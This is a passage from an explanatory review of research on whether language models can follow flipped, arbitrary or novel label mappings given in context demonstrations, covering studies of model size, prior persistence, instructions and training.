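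Results for the other models contradict the claim that small models cannot override learned labels at all. After eight flipped demonstrations, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the true label for only 37.4% of short film reviews and followed the flipped mapping on the other 62.6%. Its accuracy with default labels was 91.9%, so it moved about 65% of the way to complete reversal, which would be 8.1%. On long reviews, its accuracy fell to 41.1% and that of Mistral-7B-Instruct fell to 37.0%. Both models have at most a twentieth as many parameters as the GPT-3 model whose accuracy fell only to chance in 2023.

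In this study, the extent to which predictions followed flipped labels didn't consistently rise or fall with model size. Among the three Gemma models, accuracy on short reviews with eight flipped demonstrations was 66.9% at 1 billion weights, 81.6% at 4 billion and 63.0% at 12 billion, so the 4-billion-weight model kept closest to the ordinary meaning of the labels. The base Llama model, with 8 billion weights, followed the flipped labels further than the 12-billion-weight Gemma, though only the Gemma model had been instruction-tuned.

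### What else favoured the old mapping

Every prompt in Krishna Kumar's study opened with an instruction, unlike the prompts Wei and colleagues used, and its wording was the same whether the labels were correct or flipped. For film reviews, the instruction described the model as a sentiment classifier and asked it to classify the review as POS or NEG. A model that answers POS for a favourable review after flipped demonstrations may be relying on its prior or following the instruction.

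In an earlier side experiment with arbitrary labels, Wei and colleagues replaced the prompt's neutral layout with one that used words evoking the task, such as "Review" and "Sentiment". The smallest Codex model then did worse on all three datasets they tried, while the largest was relatively unaffected. Krishna Kumar's instruction could therefore matter most for small models.

Mishra and colleagues provide some evidence that instructions affect predictions less than examples do. They gave Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B demonstrations with swapped labels, then added the original codebook, which defines every category in words. They measured agreement with the original labels using weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed and false labels. Adding the codebook raised this score by at most 0.048, and in one of six comparisons the score fell by 0.028. However, their demonstrations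 were the examples most similar to each query, which probably gave them more influence than randomly chosen ones would have had. The direct test for Krishna Kumar's models would be to rerun the same prompts without the instruction.

Eight demonstrations may also be too few to show how far predictions can follow flipped labels. Base Llama's accuracy on short reviews fell from 66.4% with four flipped demonstrations to 37.4% with eight, and several other models' accuracy was still falling steeply when the experiment stopped. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* includes a flipped-label test on financial news with three labels, where changing the model's answers took substantially more demonstrations than making it adopt a persona.

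Krishna Kumar also excluded every answer that did not match a label. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without demonstrations, this removed 12.2% of answers on long film reviews and 12.9% on news topics, but only 0.1% on short reviews. If contradictory demonstrations make a model more likely to give answers that match no label, the published percentages cover only the remaining answers. The exclusions can hardly account for the results on short reviews, but they might alter those on news topics.

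The software also cut prompts to 2,048 tokens by removing text from the beginning, where the instruction was, so some prompts with eight long reviews may have lost the instruction and their earliest demonstrations. This may partly explain why Mistral-7B followed flipped labels more on long reviews than on short ones, and why its accuracy with default labels dropped from 90.9% with four long reviews to 76.0% with eight.

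### Size in newer models

Gao and Gao provide the best-controlled recent comparison of sizes, testing four base models from the Qwen3 family with twelve demonstrations and the same prompts. The table gives the average margin, in nats, for the label the demonstrations support.

| Model | Default labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.30 | +0.14 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.40 | +0.35 |
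| Qwen3 8B | 6.74 | +1.05 |

Model size matters, but the change is gradual and happens far below the sizes that Wei and colleagues called large. With flipped labels, the original and new mappings nearly tie in the two smallest models. At 8 billion parameters, the average margin favours the new mapping by a factor of nearly three, still far short of the margin with default labels.

P, the pull of word meaning, grew with size as well, from 1.10 nats in the smallest model to 2.85 in the largest, while R, the pull of the demonstrations, rose from 1.07 to 3.90. Larger models thus have stronger priors and still follow flipped labels more, because the influence of the demonstrations grows faster. (Gao and Gao trace this to a changing balance among attention heads.)

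Even smaller models respond somewhat to flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* covers models with about 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights, some of which replace attention with a running summary of the text so far. On the tasks that test understanding of a passage, flipped demonstrations raised every model's score against the flipped labels. The models were therefore not completely indifferent to the new mapping, but they may not have overridden the old one, because a model that starts well below chance on flipped labels can improve a great deal just by losing its prior.

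A larger model can also fail. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma-2 27B on a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "Yes" and "No" swapped in the examples. They report that the model "struggles severely" when learning from the prompt alone, and that further training on the same examples worked much better. This puzzle is harder than judging a film review because the model must work out where the steps lead before it can reverse the answer. The result suggests that a model may flip labels on an easy task but fail on a difficult one, as GPT-3 may have done on duplicate questions.

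The larger model was also not always more affected by flipped labels in Mishra and colleagues' political texts. With the codebook in the prompt, exchanging the labels lowered Mistral-7B's F1 by 0.085, 0.162 and 0.319 on the three tasks. F1 for Llama-3.3-70B, which has ten times as many weights, fell by 0.027, 0.073 and 0.376, which is less on two tasks and more on one. The models come from different families, so other differences in training may explain these results.

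There appears to be no published flipped-label test on the leading closed models of 2025 and 2026. The nearest recent evidence from a very large model concerns images. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) edited pictures to contradict what models learned in training. One shows a peacock with three legs, and models asked to count the legs often answer "2". The demonstrations were other pictures, some equally unusual, paired with correct answers.

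Sixteen demonstrations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B on the edited pictures by 27.2 points, but changed its accuracy on ordinary ones by only 2.9. The 32B version gained 15.1 points on the edited pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. The 4B and 8B versions gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the edited pictures. The 8B version got 11.5 points worse on the edited pictures when judging which way an object faced. If the demonstrations had only disrupted the large models' predictions, accuracy should not have improved so selectively.

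Model size again left much unexplained, since the gain over edited and ordinary pictures together ranged from 9.7 to 30.3 points among five models with roughly 30 billion weights. The task also differs from label flipping because the demonstrations contradict an expectation about peacocks without changing what "3" means. Wang and colleagues describe the effect as a shift of probability between two existing ways of answering, from recalling how many legs a bird usually has to counting the legs in the picture. A model can make that shift without learning a new meaning for any label.

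## Do more demonstrations remove the prior, or does a trace remain?

Most of these flipped-label tests stop after 8 to 32 demonstrations, often while the model's answers are still changing. If the model hasn't fully adopted the flipped labels by then, more demonstrations might close the gap, or part of it might remain however many are added. The best evidence that part of it remains comes from Kossen and colleagues, who tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models in 2023 and tracked their predictions as demonstrations were added, from none until the prompt was full.

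### One pass through the prompt

Kossen and colleagues ran the model once over a long prompt and read its probabilities just before each label, which gave them predictions for every number of demonstrations. They used the same method in their random-label tests.

Suppose the labels are flipped, and the prompt contains "Subpar acting." labelled Positive, "Beautiful film." labelled Negative and "Amazing." labelled Negative. Before the first label the model has seen no demonstrations, so its prediction there is zero-shot. Before the second label it has seen one demonstration, and before the third it has seen two. One pass through *N* labelled texts therefore gives

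P(*y*₁ | *x*₁), P(*y*₂ | *x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂), …, P(*y*ₙ | *x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ₙ) for every *n* up to *N*

The model predicts each label in turn, then uses the label given in the prompt, not its own guess, as evidence for the next prediction. An early error therefore doesn't spread. But one pass gives only one prediction for each number of demonstrations, so Kossen and colleagues averaged the results over 100 random draws of demonstrations.

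They replaced the default labels with either flipped labels or the arbitrary labels A and B, and scored predictions against the replacements. They tried both assignments of the arbitrary labels, with A as negative and B as positive, and the reverse.

### Better than chance, but less certain

With flipped labels, accuracy rose significantly above the level of guessing. The models therefore overrode the prior to some extent. Their confidence, however, levelled off below where it stood with default labels. Kossen and colleagues measured this with entropy, which shows how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the labels:

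entropy = −Σ P(*y*) ln P(*y*)

Entropy is zero when the model is certain, 0.69 when it is evenly split between two labels, and 1.39 when it is evenly split among four. The table shows how much higher average entropy was with flipped labels than with default labels at the longest prompts.

| Model | Film reviews (SST-2) | Subjective or objective | Financial news | News topics (AG News) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
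| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.52 | −0.01 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

If a model gave its preferred label a probability of 0.98 on every film review with default labels, an entropy increase of 0.17 would lower that probability to about 0.92, and an increase of 0.52 would lower it to about 0.69. On news topics, the 70B model's average entropy with flipped labels must have been at least 1.00. An entropy of 1.00 is between that of an even choice of two topics and that of an even choice of three.

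The news figure overstates the difference between the tasks because four labels allow twice as much entropy as two. The four labels also have no natural opposites, so Kossen and colleagues rotated them, so that "world" became "sports", "sports" became "business", and so on. A model can flip film review labels by reversing its usual answer, but with the news topics it has to learn four new pairings. On financial news they rotated three labels, which changes even the meaning of "neutral".

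The gap on film reviews shrank by two thirds between the 7B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2, but the gap on news topics grew. The gap also widens when a model becomes more certain with default labels, so a growing gap doesn't necessarily mean that larger models handle flipped labels worse.

LLaMA-2's gaps were smallest on the dataset of subjective and objective sentences, where even the smallest models in Wei and colleagues' study had followed flipped labels. This fits the idea that the gap reflects how strongly the label words are tied to their usual categories.

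Kossen and colleagues write that their results don't support Wei and colleagues' claim that large models can override what they learned in pretraining. The data conflict less than this suggests. Wei and colleagues asked whether the predictions change direction, which they do on many tasks in both studies, whereas Kossen and colleagues asked whether the old preference disappears.

### Default, arbitrary, flipped

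The models learned default labels fastest, arbitrary labels more slowly and flipped labels slowest. All three sets of demonstrations divide the reviews into the same two groups and differ only in the names of those groups, so a learner with no expectations about the names would learn all three at the same rate.

Arbitrary labels such as A and B serve as a baseline for default and flipped labels. The models learned default labels faster than arbitrary ones and flipped labels more slowly, so the words' meanings helped in the first case and interfered in the second. If contradictory examples made a model treat "positive" as an arbitrary label, flipped labels would be as easy to learn as A and B. The models learned A and B about equally well in either direction, which suggests that swapping labels is difficult only when the words already have meanings.

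The dispute over rewriting is about this asymmetry, but the order of learning alone doesn't show that the prior leaves a permanent trace. For example, a learner might have a prior worth 2 nats, with each demonstration adding 0.5 nats in favour of the mapping shown.

| Demonstrations | Default margin | Arbitrary margin | Flipped margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 |

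This learner also learns flipped labels last, and its margin on them always stays 4 nats below its margin on default labels. But after 20 demonstrations it gives the right label a probability above 0.999 in all three cases, so the difference in entropy nearly disappears and the prior has only delayed learning. The case for a limit therefore depends on the levelling off, which suggests that new demonstrations stopped adding evidence before they had outweighed the prior.

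### Is the gap permanent?

Kossen and colleagues conclude that what a model learned in pretraining has "a permanent effect" that demonstrations cannot overcome. They add that they couldn't test longer prompts because the models had reached their input limits. LLaMA and Falcon accept about 2,000 tokens and LLaMA-2 about 4,000, whereas many current models accept hundreds of thousands. These limits matter because a curve that is still rising slowly can look flat over the last part of a short prompt.

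Recent experiments on open models do little to settle whether more demonstrations remove the prior, since most use too few to reveal a plateau. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* uses up to 128 demonstrations and fits the results with a curve that keeps rising, but ever more slowly. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* found similarly shaped learning curves in models with and without attention, though models with attention gained the most from more demonstrations.

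Performance also often levels off when nothing contradicts the prior. Bornschein and colleagues tested Gemma-2 27B on 23 reasoning tasks with their normal answers. Prompting alone averaged 64.6% accuracy when 30 examples were available and 64.2% when there were usually 150, even though they reported the best result from prompts of up to 100 examples. Models seem to make limited use of long prompts, perhaps partly because they give more weight to the demonstrations nearest the query. The flipped-label curves may have flattened for this reason, leaving the prior in place because extra demonstrations no longer added evidence. If so, a model that used long prompts better might close the gap.

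Opposition from the prior may explain only part of the gap between default and flipped labels. The meanings of default labels help the model, and flipping the labels removes that help as well as setting the prior against the new mapping. Comparing flipped labels with arbitrary ones would isolate the opposition. Kossen and colleagues' summary figures compare flipped labels with default ones, so they combine both effects.

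Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give a theoretical reason to expect a delay. They consider a user who consistently writes a familiar task in notation that pretraining never paired with it. Each demonstration adds evidence for the intended task, but the odd notation counts against it only once, however often the prompt repeats it. With *N* demonstrations, the error in the model's predicted probability is at most

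β*e*^(−α*N*) + ε

Here α depends on how well the demonstrations distinguish the intended task from its closest alternative, and β includes a fixed penalty for the notation. The part of the bound containing α and β shrinks towards zero as demonstrations accumulate. The other term, ε, is the difference between the real network and the idealised one in the theory, and it need not shrink. Any lasting trace of the prior would have to be in ε, which the theory bounds only under further assumptions.

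The theorem is about unfamiliar instructions for a familiar task, so it applies to flipped labels only by analogy. It also requires the intended task to have had some probability in pretraining, which may be true of "give the opposite sentiment" but is less obviously true of rotating the labels of four news topics.

Calling the trace permanent is therefore too strong. Kossen and colleagues found that a gap persisted to the end of the prompt in most cases where their models could do the task at all, but on film reviews it was already small in their largest model. A small loss of confidence may not change any answers on easy reviews, but it makes errors more likely on difficult ones.

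### Does it help to announce the flip?

Kossen and colleagues tried asking the model directly for reversed labels, putting one of three instructions before the demonstrations. One stated that "negative means positive and positive means negative", another said to ignore all prior knowledge, and the third said to flip the meaning of all answers.

The instructions helped most on film reviews with LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B, improving predictions when there were few demonstrations. With more demonstrations, performance sometimes dipped, and none of the three instructions helped at the longest prompts. Performance again levelled off below the default case. The instructions had surprisingly little effect on LLaMA-2-70B.

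It makes sense that an announcement would stop helping once the demonstrations have made the rule clear, but the gap that remained with both is harder to explain. If the models were only unsure which mapping applied, stating the rule should have removed the doubt. Either they could not make much use of the statement, or they identified the rule but had difficulty applying it against their prior. Kossen and colleagues thought a more capable model might reverse its zero-shot predictions perfectly when told to, but they weren't sure its learning from flipped examples would then match the default case.

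Instruction-tuned models of the time also followed such instructions unevenly. *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (2023) tested four model families on nine text classification datasets, with instructions that assigned label words in natural, neutral or unnatural ways. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones when the assignments were natural or neutral. When the assignments were unnatural, the models' results diverged sharply, even within a family when the label words changed.

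A later experiment shows that a statement can reverse a preference without any examples. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as if it were another and had it complete a sentence. In their illustration, "letter" is to mean "mouse", and the sentence is about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. Across 870 ordered word pairs, the average probability of the substitute word rose from 0% to 59%, while the ordinary word's fell from 18% to 2%.

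The increase to 59% is partly due to the instruction mentioning the substitute word, since models tend to repeat words they have just read. Goworek and Dubossarsky saw smaller increases even in sentences where the redefinition made no sense. The task also measures which word the model produces, whereas the instruction was about how to interpret a word. But repetition doesn't explain why the ordinary word became so much less likely, since the instruction mentions that word too.

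One ordinary sentence in which a mouse eats crumbs was enough to undo the redefinition and make "mouse" the more likely completion again. A sentence that used "letter" in the new sense barely changed the probabilities. Once a prompt states the rule, examples that agree with it may add little, which resembles what Kossen and colleagues found when they combined an announcement with many flipped examples. However, the redefinition result comes from a single model, and one example sentence is much less evidence than a full prompt of examples.

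Examples can also override an explicit instruction that they contradict. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) gave 13 models an instruction, such as to always answer "USA", followed by 1 to 50 prewritten earlier replies that all violated it. When both the instructed and the contrary answer were fixed phrases, the average rate at which models followed the instruction ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B.

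Earlier training sometimes made a large difference. When the instruction told Claude Opus 4.6 to state something true or in keeping with its trained values and the examples showed the opposite, the model followed the instruction 87% of the time. When the two were reversed, it followed the instruction 6% of the time. Earlier training can still determine whether a 2026 model follows the instruction or the examples, even when as many as 50 examples oppose that training. However, the effect was close to zero in several other models, and values instilled after pretraining are not the same as the meaning of a label word.

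### What training can do that a prompt did not

Training on the examples is a useful comparison because it gives the model the same information as prompting but changes its weights. Bornschein and colleagues compared three methods on the puzzle about returning to the starting point, with "Yes" and "No" swapped. The model read the examples in its prompt, trained on them one at a time, or trained on prompts containing several examples and then saw examples again when tested. Both kinds of training did much better than prompting alone, and the last method did best.

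With fewer than ten examples, training one example at a time had a misleading advantage over prompting. The trained model was close to guessing, while the prompted model scored below chance because it was solving the puzzle but giving the answer under the old labels.

Some of training's later advantage over prompting is unrelated to flipped labels. On the 23 reasoning tasks with normal answers, Gemma-2 27B averaged 72.6% accuracy after training on all the available examples, 64.2% with prompting, and 81.8% with the combined method. We therefore can't tell from the flipped puzzle alone how much of the difference comes from the prior, but its results do show that the examples contained enough information for the model to do much better than it did from the prompt.

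Announcing the flip substantially improved both trained versions. The announcement appeared in the training prompts as well as the test prompts, so the model could learn how to use it. Kossen and colleagues' models had no such training.

*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* separates learning a new mapping from learning to follow demonstrations. In symbol tuning, a model trains on prompts that have no task instructions and whose labels are arbitrary numbers, words or character strings. The model must therefore work out from the demonstrations how inputs map to labels. The 2023 experiments used 22 datasets and about 30,000 such symbols, and trained Flan-PaLM models for at most a few thousand steps.

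The symbol-tuning prompts contained no flipped labels, yet the tuning raised accuracy on new datasets with flipped labels by an average of 26.5, 33.7 and 34.0 percentage points for the 8B, 62B and 540B models. Before tuning, the models followed the old mapping. Afterwards, their average accuracy on the flipped labels was not significantly above chance. They clearly followed the flipped mapping on three datasets, but overall the tuning did more to remove the prior's advantage than to reverse it.

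These tests used only four demonstrations per class, so they give little evidence about where the effect of longer prompts would level off. They do show that a model's response to flipped labels can change a great deal without any training on the flipped mapping. But the smallest model's accuracy with ordinary labels fell by 6 to 7 points, as if it had learned to discount word meaning even where it was useful. The 540B model gained 1 to 2 points with ordinary labels while also following flipped ones more, so relying more on the demonstrations didn't require losing the prior.

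The demonstrations contain enough information to train on, and the network's basic design allows it to follow flipped labels better after modest changes to its weights, so neither seems to be the source of the limit. The limit lies at least partly in how the weights left by earlier training turn demonstrations into predictions. If so, the size of any remaining trace should vary with how a model was trained, and the gap Kossen and colleagues measured in 2023 is a property of the models they tested rather than of in-context learning.

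## Can models learn mappings that pretraining could not have supplied?

A model that labels favourable reviews "foo" uses a mapping that was almost certainly absent from its training data. But it could already tell favourable reviews from hostile ones, so the prompt only had to supply the names. The model would have to learn far more if the labels depended on an unfamiliar distinction, such as which of two unknown critics wrote each review.

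A model needs much less evidence to learn new names for familiar classes than to learn a new distinction. Once it recognises that a prompt is about sentiment, a single labelled review settles which of two names goes with which class. If the labels don't follow a familiar distinction, there are 1,024 ways to assign two labels to ten reviews, and the model can't infer the tenth review's label from the other nine unless it finds a rule that connects them.

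Flipped and arbitrary labels change only the names of the classes, so neither shows whether a model can learn a new distinction. The term "task learning" covers both new names and new distinctions, since Pan and colleagues apply it to any pairing of inputs and labels absent from pretraining.

### Solving the task, then naming the answer

Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, propose that models handle unusual labels in two steps. The model first infers the answer in a form that doesn't depend on the label words, then converts it into whichever word the demonstrations use, a step they call verbalization. On this account, replacing "true" and "false" with "cat" and "dog" affects only the second step.

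Tao and colleagues tested this by copying part of one computation into another. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, called a representation, for every token. After the final layer, the last token's representation determines the answer. The researchers gave a model a prompt about whether one sentence follows from another, with the labels "true" and "false", and the model answered "true". They gave it a second prompt with different test sentences and the labels "cat" (for true) and "dog" (for false), and it answered "dog". Then they ran the second prompt again, but at one layer they replaced the last token's representation with the one from the first prompt.

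If the swap happens in an early layer, the first prompt's answer doesn't exist yet, so the model should still output "dog". If it happens near the end, the answer is already a word, and the model should output "true". But if the answer exists at some middle layer without a word attached, a swap there should produce "cat". That is the first prompt's answer in the second prompt's vocabulary, and neither prompt produces it alone.

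In Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers, "cat" appeared most often when the swap was around layers 18 to 20. Tao and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, and on sentiment and topic datasets as well as inference. They generally used cases where the model was already more than 70% accurate, so the experiment helps explain how models succeed with odd labels but doesn't measure how often they succeed.

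The result suggests that demonstrations labelled "cat" and "dog" teach the model very little about inference. The later layers could use an answer computed under "true" and "false", so the model seems to have had the distinction already and to have taken only the names from the prompt. (Gao and Gao have traced how models retrieve an arbitrary label to a circuit of attention heads.)

### How hard is renaming?

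Models can struggle to learn a mapping even when the label names are new. When Wei and colleagues used "foo" and "bar" as labels in 2023, small models could beat chance with few demonstrations on film reviews, financial news and a few other datasets. Entailment and hate speech were harder. With eight demonstrations per class, PaLM 8B and 62B stayed near chance on entailment, and only PaLM 540B did clearly better. The two smaller Codex models scored near 50% on both tasks, while code-davinci-002 scored above 80% on both. It usually did about as well when the labels were numbers, letters or fruit.

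These jumps don't show which step the smaller models failed at. Those models may have been unable to tell the classes apart, as GPT-3 was with entailment.

Another experiment by Wei and colleagues gives a better idea of what the smaller models learned. They took demonstrations from one collection of film reviews (SST-2) and queries from another (Rotten Tomatoes), again with arbitrary labels.

| Model | Both from SST-2 | Queries from Rotten Tomatoes |
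|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 80% | 54% |
| text-babbage-001 | 91% | 63% |
| text-curie-001 | 94% | 90% |
| text-davinci-001 | 93% | 93% |

To label negative reviews "foo" and positive ones "bar", the two smallest models seem to have relied on something narrower than sentiment, because what they learned didn't carry over to a different collection of reviews. The larger models behaved as though they had attached the names to sentiment itself.

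In *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2024) tested the naming step separately. They prompted LLaMA2-70B with 32 demonstrations, each with a label word, such as "positive", as the input and a random token assigned to it as the output. The query was always a word from the demonstrations, so the model only had to look up its token. Its F1 score averaged about 93% with two labels and 94% with four, but only 60% on a topic dataset with many more labels. A linear regression fitted to the same kind of pairs made almost no errors.

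Even though the task needs only lookup, the model did better when pretraining could have supplied the pairing. On the dataset with many topics, its score rose from 60% to 96% when each label word was paired with a synonym and to 85% when it was paired with an antonym. The antonym result also fits the idea that a model can follow flipped labels by applying an operation it already has, "give the opposite answer".

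Li and colleagues argue that a model handles random labels by chaining tasks it learned in pretraining, first classifying the review and then translating the class into the new word. In support, they report that LLaMA2-70B tended to do better at labeling reviews and news with random names it could look up reliably. The correlations were between 0.34 and 0.42, so lookup skill accounts for less than a fifth of the variation.

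It's also unclear how pretraining could have taught a model to translate "positive" into a random token. Li and colleagues answer that a series of synonyms can connect almost any two words. Their example ends with "positive" paired with "tang" and "negative" with "or", and the model learned such pairs, scoring above 90%. Scores fell as the series grew longer, as the theory predicts. But if nearly any pairing can be explained as a series of familiar steps, few successes at renaming could be evidence against the theory.

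### When the inputs are scrambled

Li and colleagues also tried the opposite, keeping the labels and altering the input texts by a consistent, reversible rule that changed even template words such as "Review" and "Sentiment". The demonstrations still contained the information needed to classify a new text, but the model could no longer rely on what it knew about the words.

With random label names and ordinary texts, LLaMA2-70B had an average F1 score above 80%. With ordinary labels and altered texts, it scored at or below the 41% expected from guessing, even when demonstrations filled the prompt. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, scored about 50% using token counts from the same examples.

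Wei and colleagues had seen something similar when they replaced words in each prompt with other words from the same prompt. Even code-davinci-002 and PaLM-540B did no better than guessing on almost all datasets when the labels were "foo" and "bar" and every input word was replaced. Small models were close to guessing when only a quarter to a half of the words were replaced.

The gap between altered labels and altered texts is strong evidence that success with "foo" and "bar" depends on knowledge the model brings to the prompt. It's weaker evidence that models can't learn new distinctions, because these tests also make the text unreadable. The model has to decipher the inputs before any of its knowledge can help, which would be difficult for a person too, as Wei and colleagues point out. The logistic regression scored only nine points above guessing, so the task wasn't easy for a conventional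 learner with a few dozen examples either. A fairer test would use inputs the model can read, divided in a way it doesn't already know.

### Numbers, private messages and invented rules

Wei and colleagues' linear classification task comes closer. Each input is a list of whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, and its label depends on whether a weighted sum of those numbers exceeds a threshold. The model sees 16 lists from each side of the threshold and has to classify a new one. The weights and the threshold are hidden and change with every prompt, so pretraining can't have supplied them.

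With 16 numbers per list, code-davinci-002 was about 69% accurate, 19 percentage points better than guessing. The smaller Codex models beat guessing by at most 9 points, which could be luck with only 100 test lists. Size made no clear difference in the PaLM family. All three models could handle lists of up to eight numbers, and longer lists didn't fit in the prompt. No model in either family beat a support vector machine, a standard statistical classifier.

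A model could score 69% without learning the weights. The published procedure appears to draw the weights as positive whole numbers, like the inputs, so lists of larger numbers tend to fall above the threshold. A rule that ignored the weights and compared each list's sum with a well-chosen cut-off would be correct about five times in six. A model could therefore do much better than guessing by associating one label with larger numbers, a distinction it can already make.

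Kossen and colleagues tested this with private messages between two of the paper's authors, which no training data contained. They took the pair's last 151 messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and removed 42 that were mostly links, summaries or meeting notes. That left 58 messages from one writer and 51 from the other, with a median length of 68 characters. The model's task was to predict who wrote each message.

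Always naming the more frequent writer would give 53% accuracy. Every model except Falcon-7B-Instruct did significantly better than guessing over 500 random draws of demonstrations. The paper plots the accuracies as curves and doesn't state the figures. LLaMA-2's accuracy rose with more demonstrations, and its larger versions did better.

The models must have learned from the prompt which writer went with which label, but it's less certain that they learned to recognise either writer's style there. The two writers may differ in some simple way that a language model already represents, such as formality or punctuation. The messages also came from a single conversation, so if the prompt includes one writer's question and the query looks like the answer, the other writer probably sent the query. Kossen and colleagues shuffled the messages, but that doesn't prevent a model from matching questions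 with answers.

*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, October 2026) had more control over what there is to learn. It used invented rules about inputs with seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high. A rule sets conditions on up to four attributes, for example that the first must be low and the third must be medium or high. Depending on the type of rule, an input is labelled positive if it meets all the conditions, at least one, or at least some fixed number. Each prompt had 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to single out one rule. The queries were evenly split between the two labels, so guessing would score 50%.

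| Model | All conditions | Any condition | At least a fixed number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83% | 80% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73% | 74% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 77% | 67% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 77% | 69% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72% | 66% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after training | 97% | 99% | 98% |

The models clearly learned something from the demonstrations, because they could not have learned from pretraining which attributes mattered. But they didn't learn the whole rule, because the labels contain no errors and a model that applied the rule correctly would be right every time. A model could reach scores like those in the first five rows by giving each query the label of the demonstrations it most resembles.

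Liu, Wan and Liu also asked the four larger models to state the rule. Qwen2.5 72B got it completely right 6% of the time on rules that require all conditions, and every other combination of model and rule type scored zero. The models typically listed nearly all the attributes as relevant. Applying the stated rules to the queries gave only 50% to 63% accuracy, well below the models' direct answers, which shows that the direct answers didn't come from those rules. Failing to state a rule doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing, since people can follow patterns they can't put into words. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't consistently help.

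The last row of the table shows that the limit isn't inherent in learning from a prompt. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on rules of the "at least a fixed number" type, both to state a rule and to label new cases. It then scored 97% to 99% on rules it hadn't seen, including the two types left out of its training, and stated the rule correctly at least 94% of the time. It still had to work out each rule from the demonstrations, with no further change to its weights, but training had taught it what kind of rule to look for, which greatly narrows the search.

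### Following the labels without learning a mapping

Demonstrations can also raise a model's score without teaching it any mapping. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, divided the improvement from five demonstrations into three parts. The first comes from the model choosing among the permitted answers, the second from writing its answer in the expected form, and the third from telling the classes apart better. They call the third part discrimination and compute it from questions that the model answered in a valid form both with and without demonstrations:

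discrimination = (wrong answers made right − right answers made wrong) / all questions

Suppose that, out of 100 answers, demonstrations correct 12 that were valid but wrong and spoil 10 that were right. Discrimination then improves by only two points. If 15 more answers become correct because the model stops replying "neutral" to a question that allows only "positive" or "negative", those 15 points count towards the first part.

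Long and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models, including ChatGPT and Llama-2-13B, on nine classification datasets. The first two parts were always positive and accounted for much of the improvement. Discrimination was erratic, and on every dataset at least one model got worse at telling the classes apart. When the demonstrations had incorrect labels, discrimination fell, but the other two parts hardly changed.

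All nine tasks in Long and colleagues' study were familiar and used ordinary labels, so the models had little left to learn. The study can't show that models would fail to learn a new mapping, but it does show that a better score with demonstrations is poor evidence that they learned one. The models discriminated better when given the demonstrations most similar to each query, but their answers then closely followed those demonstrations' labels.

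In more extreme experiments, Liu labelled all eight demonstrations "cat". The six models had recognised between 51% and 86% of the dogs with balanced labels, but now missed almost all of them. Errors on the dog queries alone can't establish override, because a model that always answers "cat" would make the same errors without learning a new mapping. That model would still score 50% on a balanced test.

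Liu then used nonsense labels, which show the copying more directly. Each demonstration had one of five labels ("foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" or "orb"), shuffled so that they followed no rule. Across four models, the five words together received 42% to 67% of the probability, and "dog" received less than 0.2%. With no mapping to learn, the models must have been reusing words they had seen in the label position. Random labels like those Min and colleagues used tend to hide this copying, because the right word is usually among them.

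Liu takes the low probability of "dog" to mean that the nonsense labels overrode the meaning of the query. But in a related test with four animal names, the three models gave "dog" a probability of 0.2% or less even without demonstrations, because nothing in the prompt indicated a one-word answer. They still ranked "dog" above the other animals at least 80% of the time. The probability of "dog" was therefore already close to zero without the nonsense labels, which may have left the model's preference for "dog" over "cat" intact. Comparing the probabilities of those two words under nonsense labels would show whether that preference survived.

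Answering "cat" after eight "cat" labels can also be reasonable, since the task may have a constant answer. Suppose a model gives that possibility a prior probability of 1% and otherwise expects cats and dogs equally often. Going by the labels alone, eight "cats" in a row are 256 times as likely if the answer is constant, which raises the probability of a constant answer to about 72%. Liu accepts that, on a Bayesian account, identical labels are strong evidence for a constant answer. The collapse on dogs therefore doesn't show that the models were reasoning badly.

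The effect of position is harder to justify this way. In one of Liu's tests, a single correctly labelled contrary example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last, just before the query, but had no effect when it came first. One "dog" label rules out a constant answer wherever it appears, so a model testing that hypothesis should have responded in both cases. Copying that favours recent labels fits this result better.

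However, copying the label vocabulary cannot explain the results on private messages or invented rules. Both labels appeared in those demonstrations, so a model that chose between them without using the query would have done no better than guessing.

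## What happens inside the network when demonstrations and word meaning disagree?

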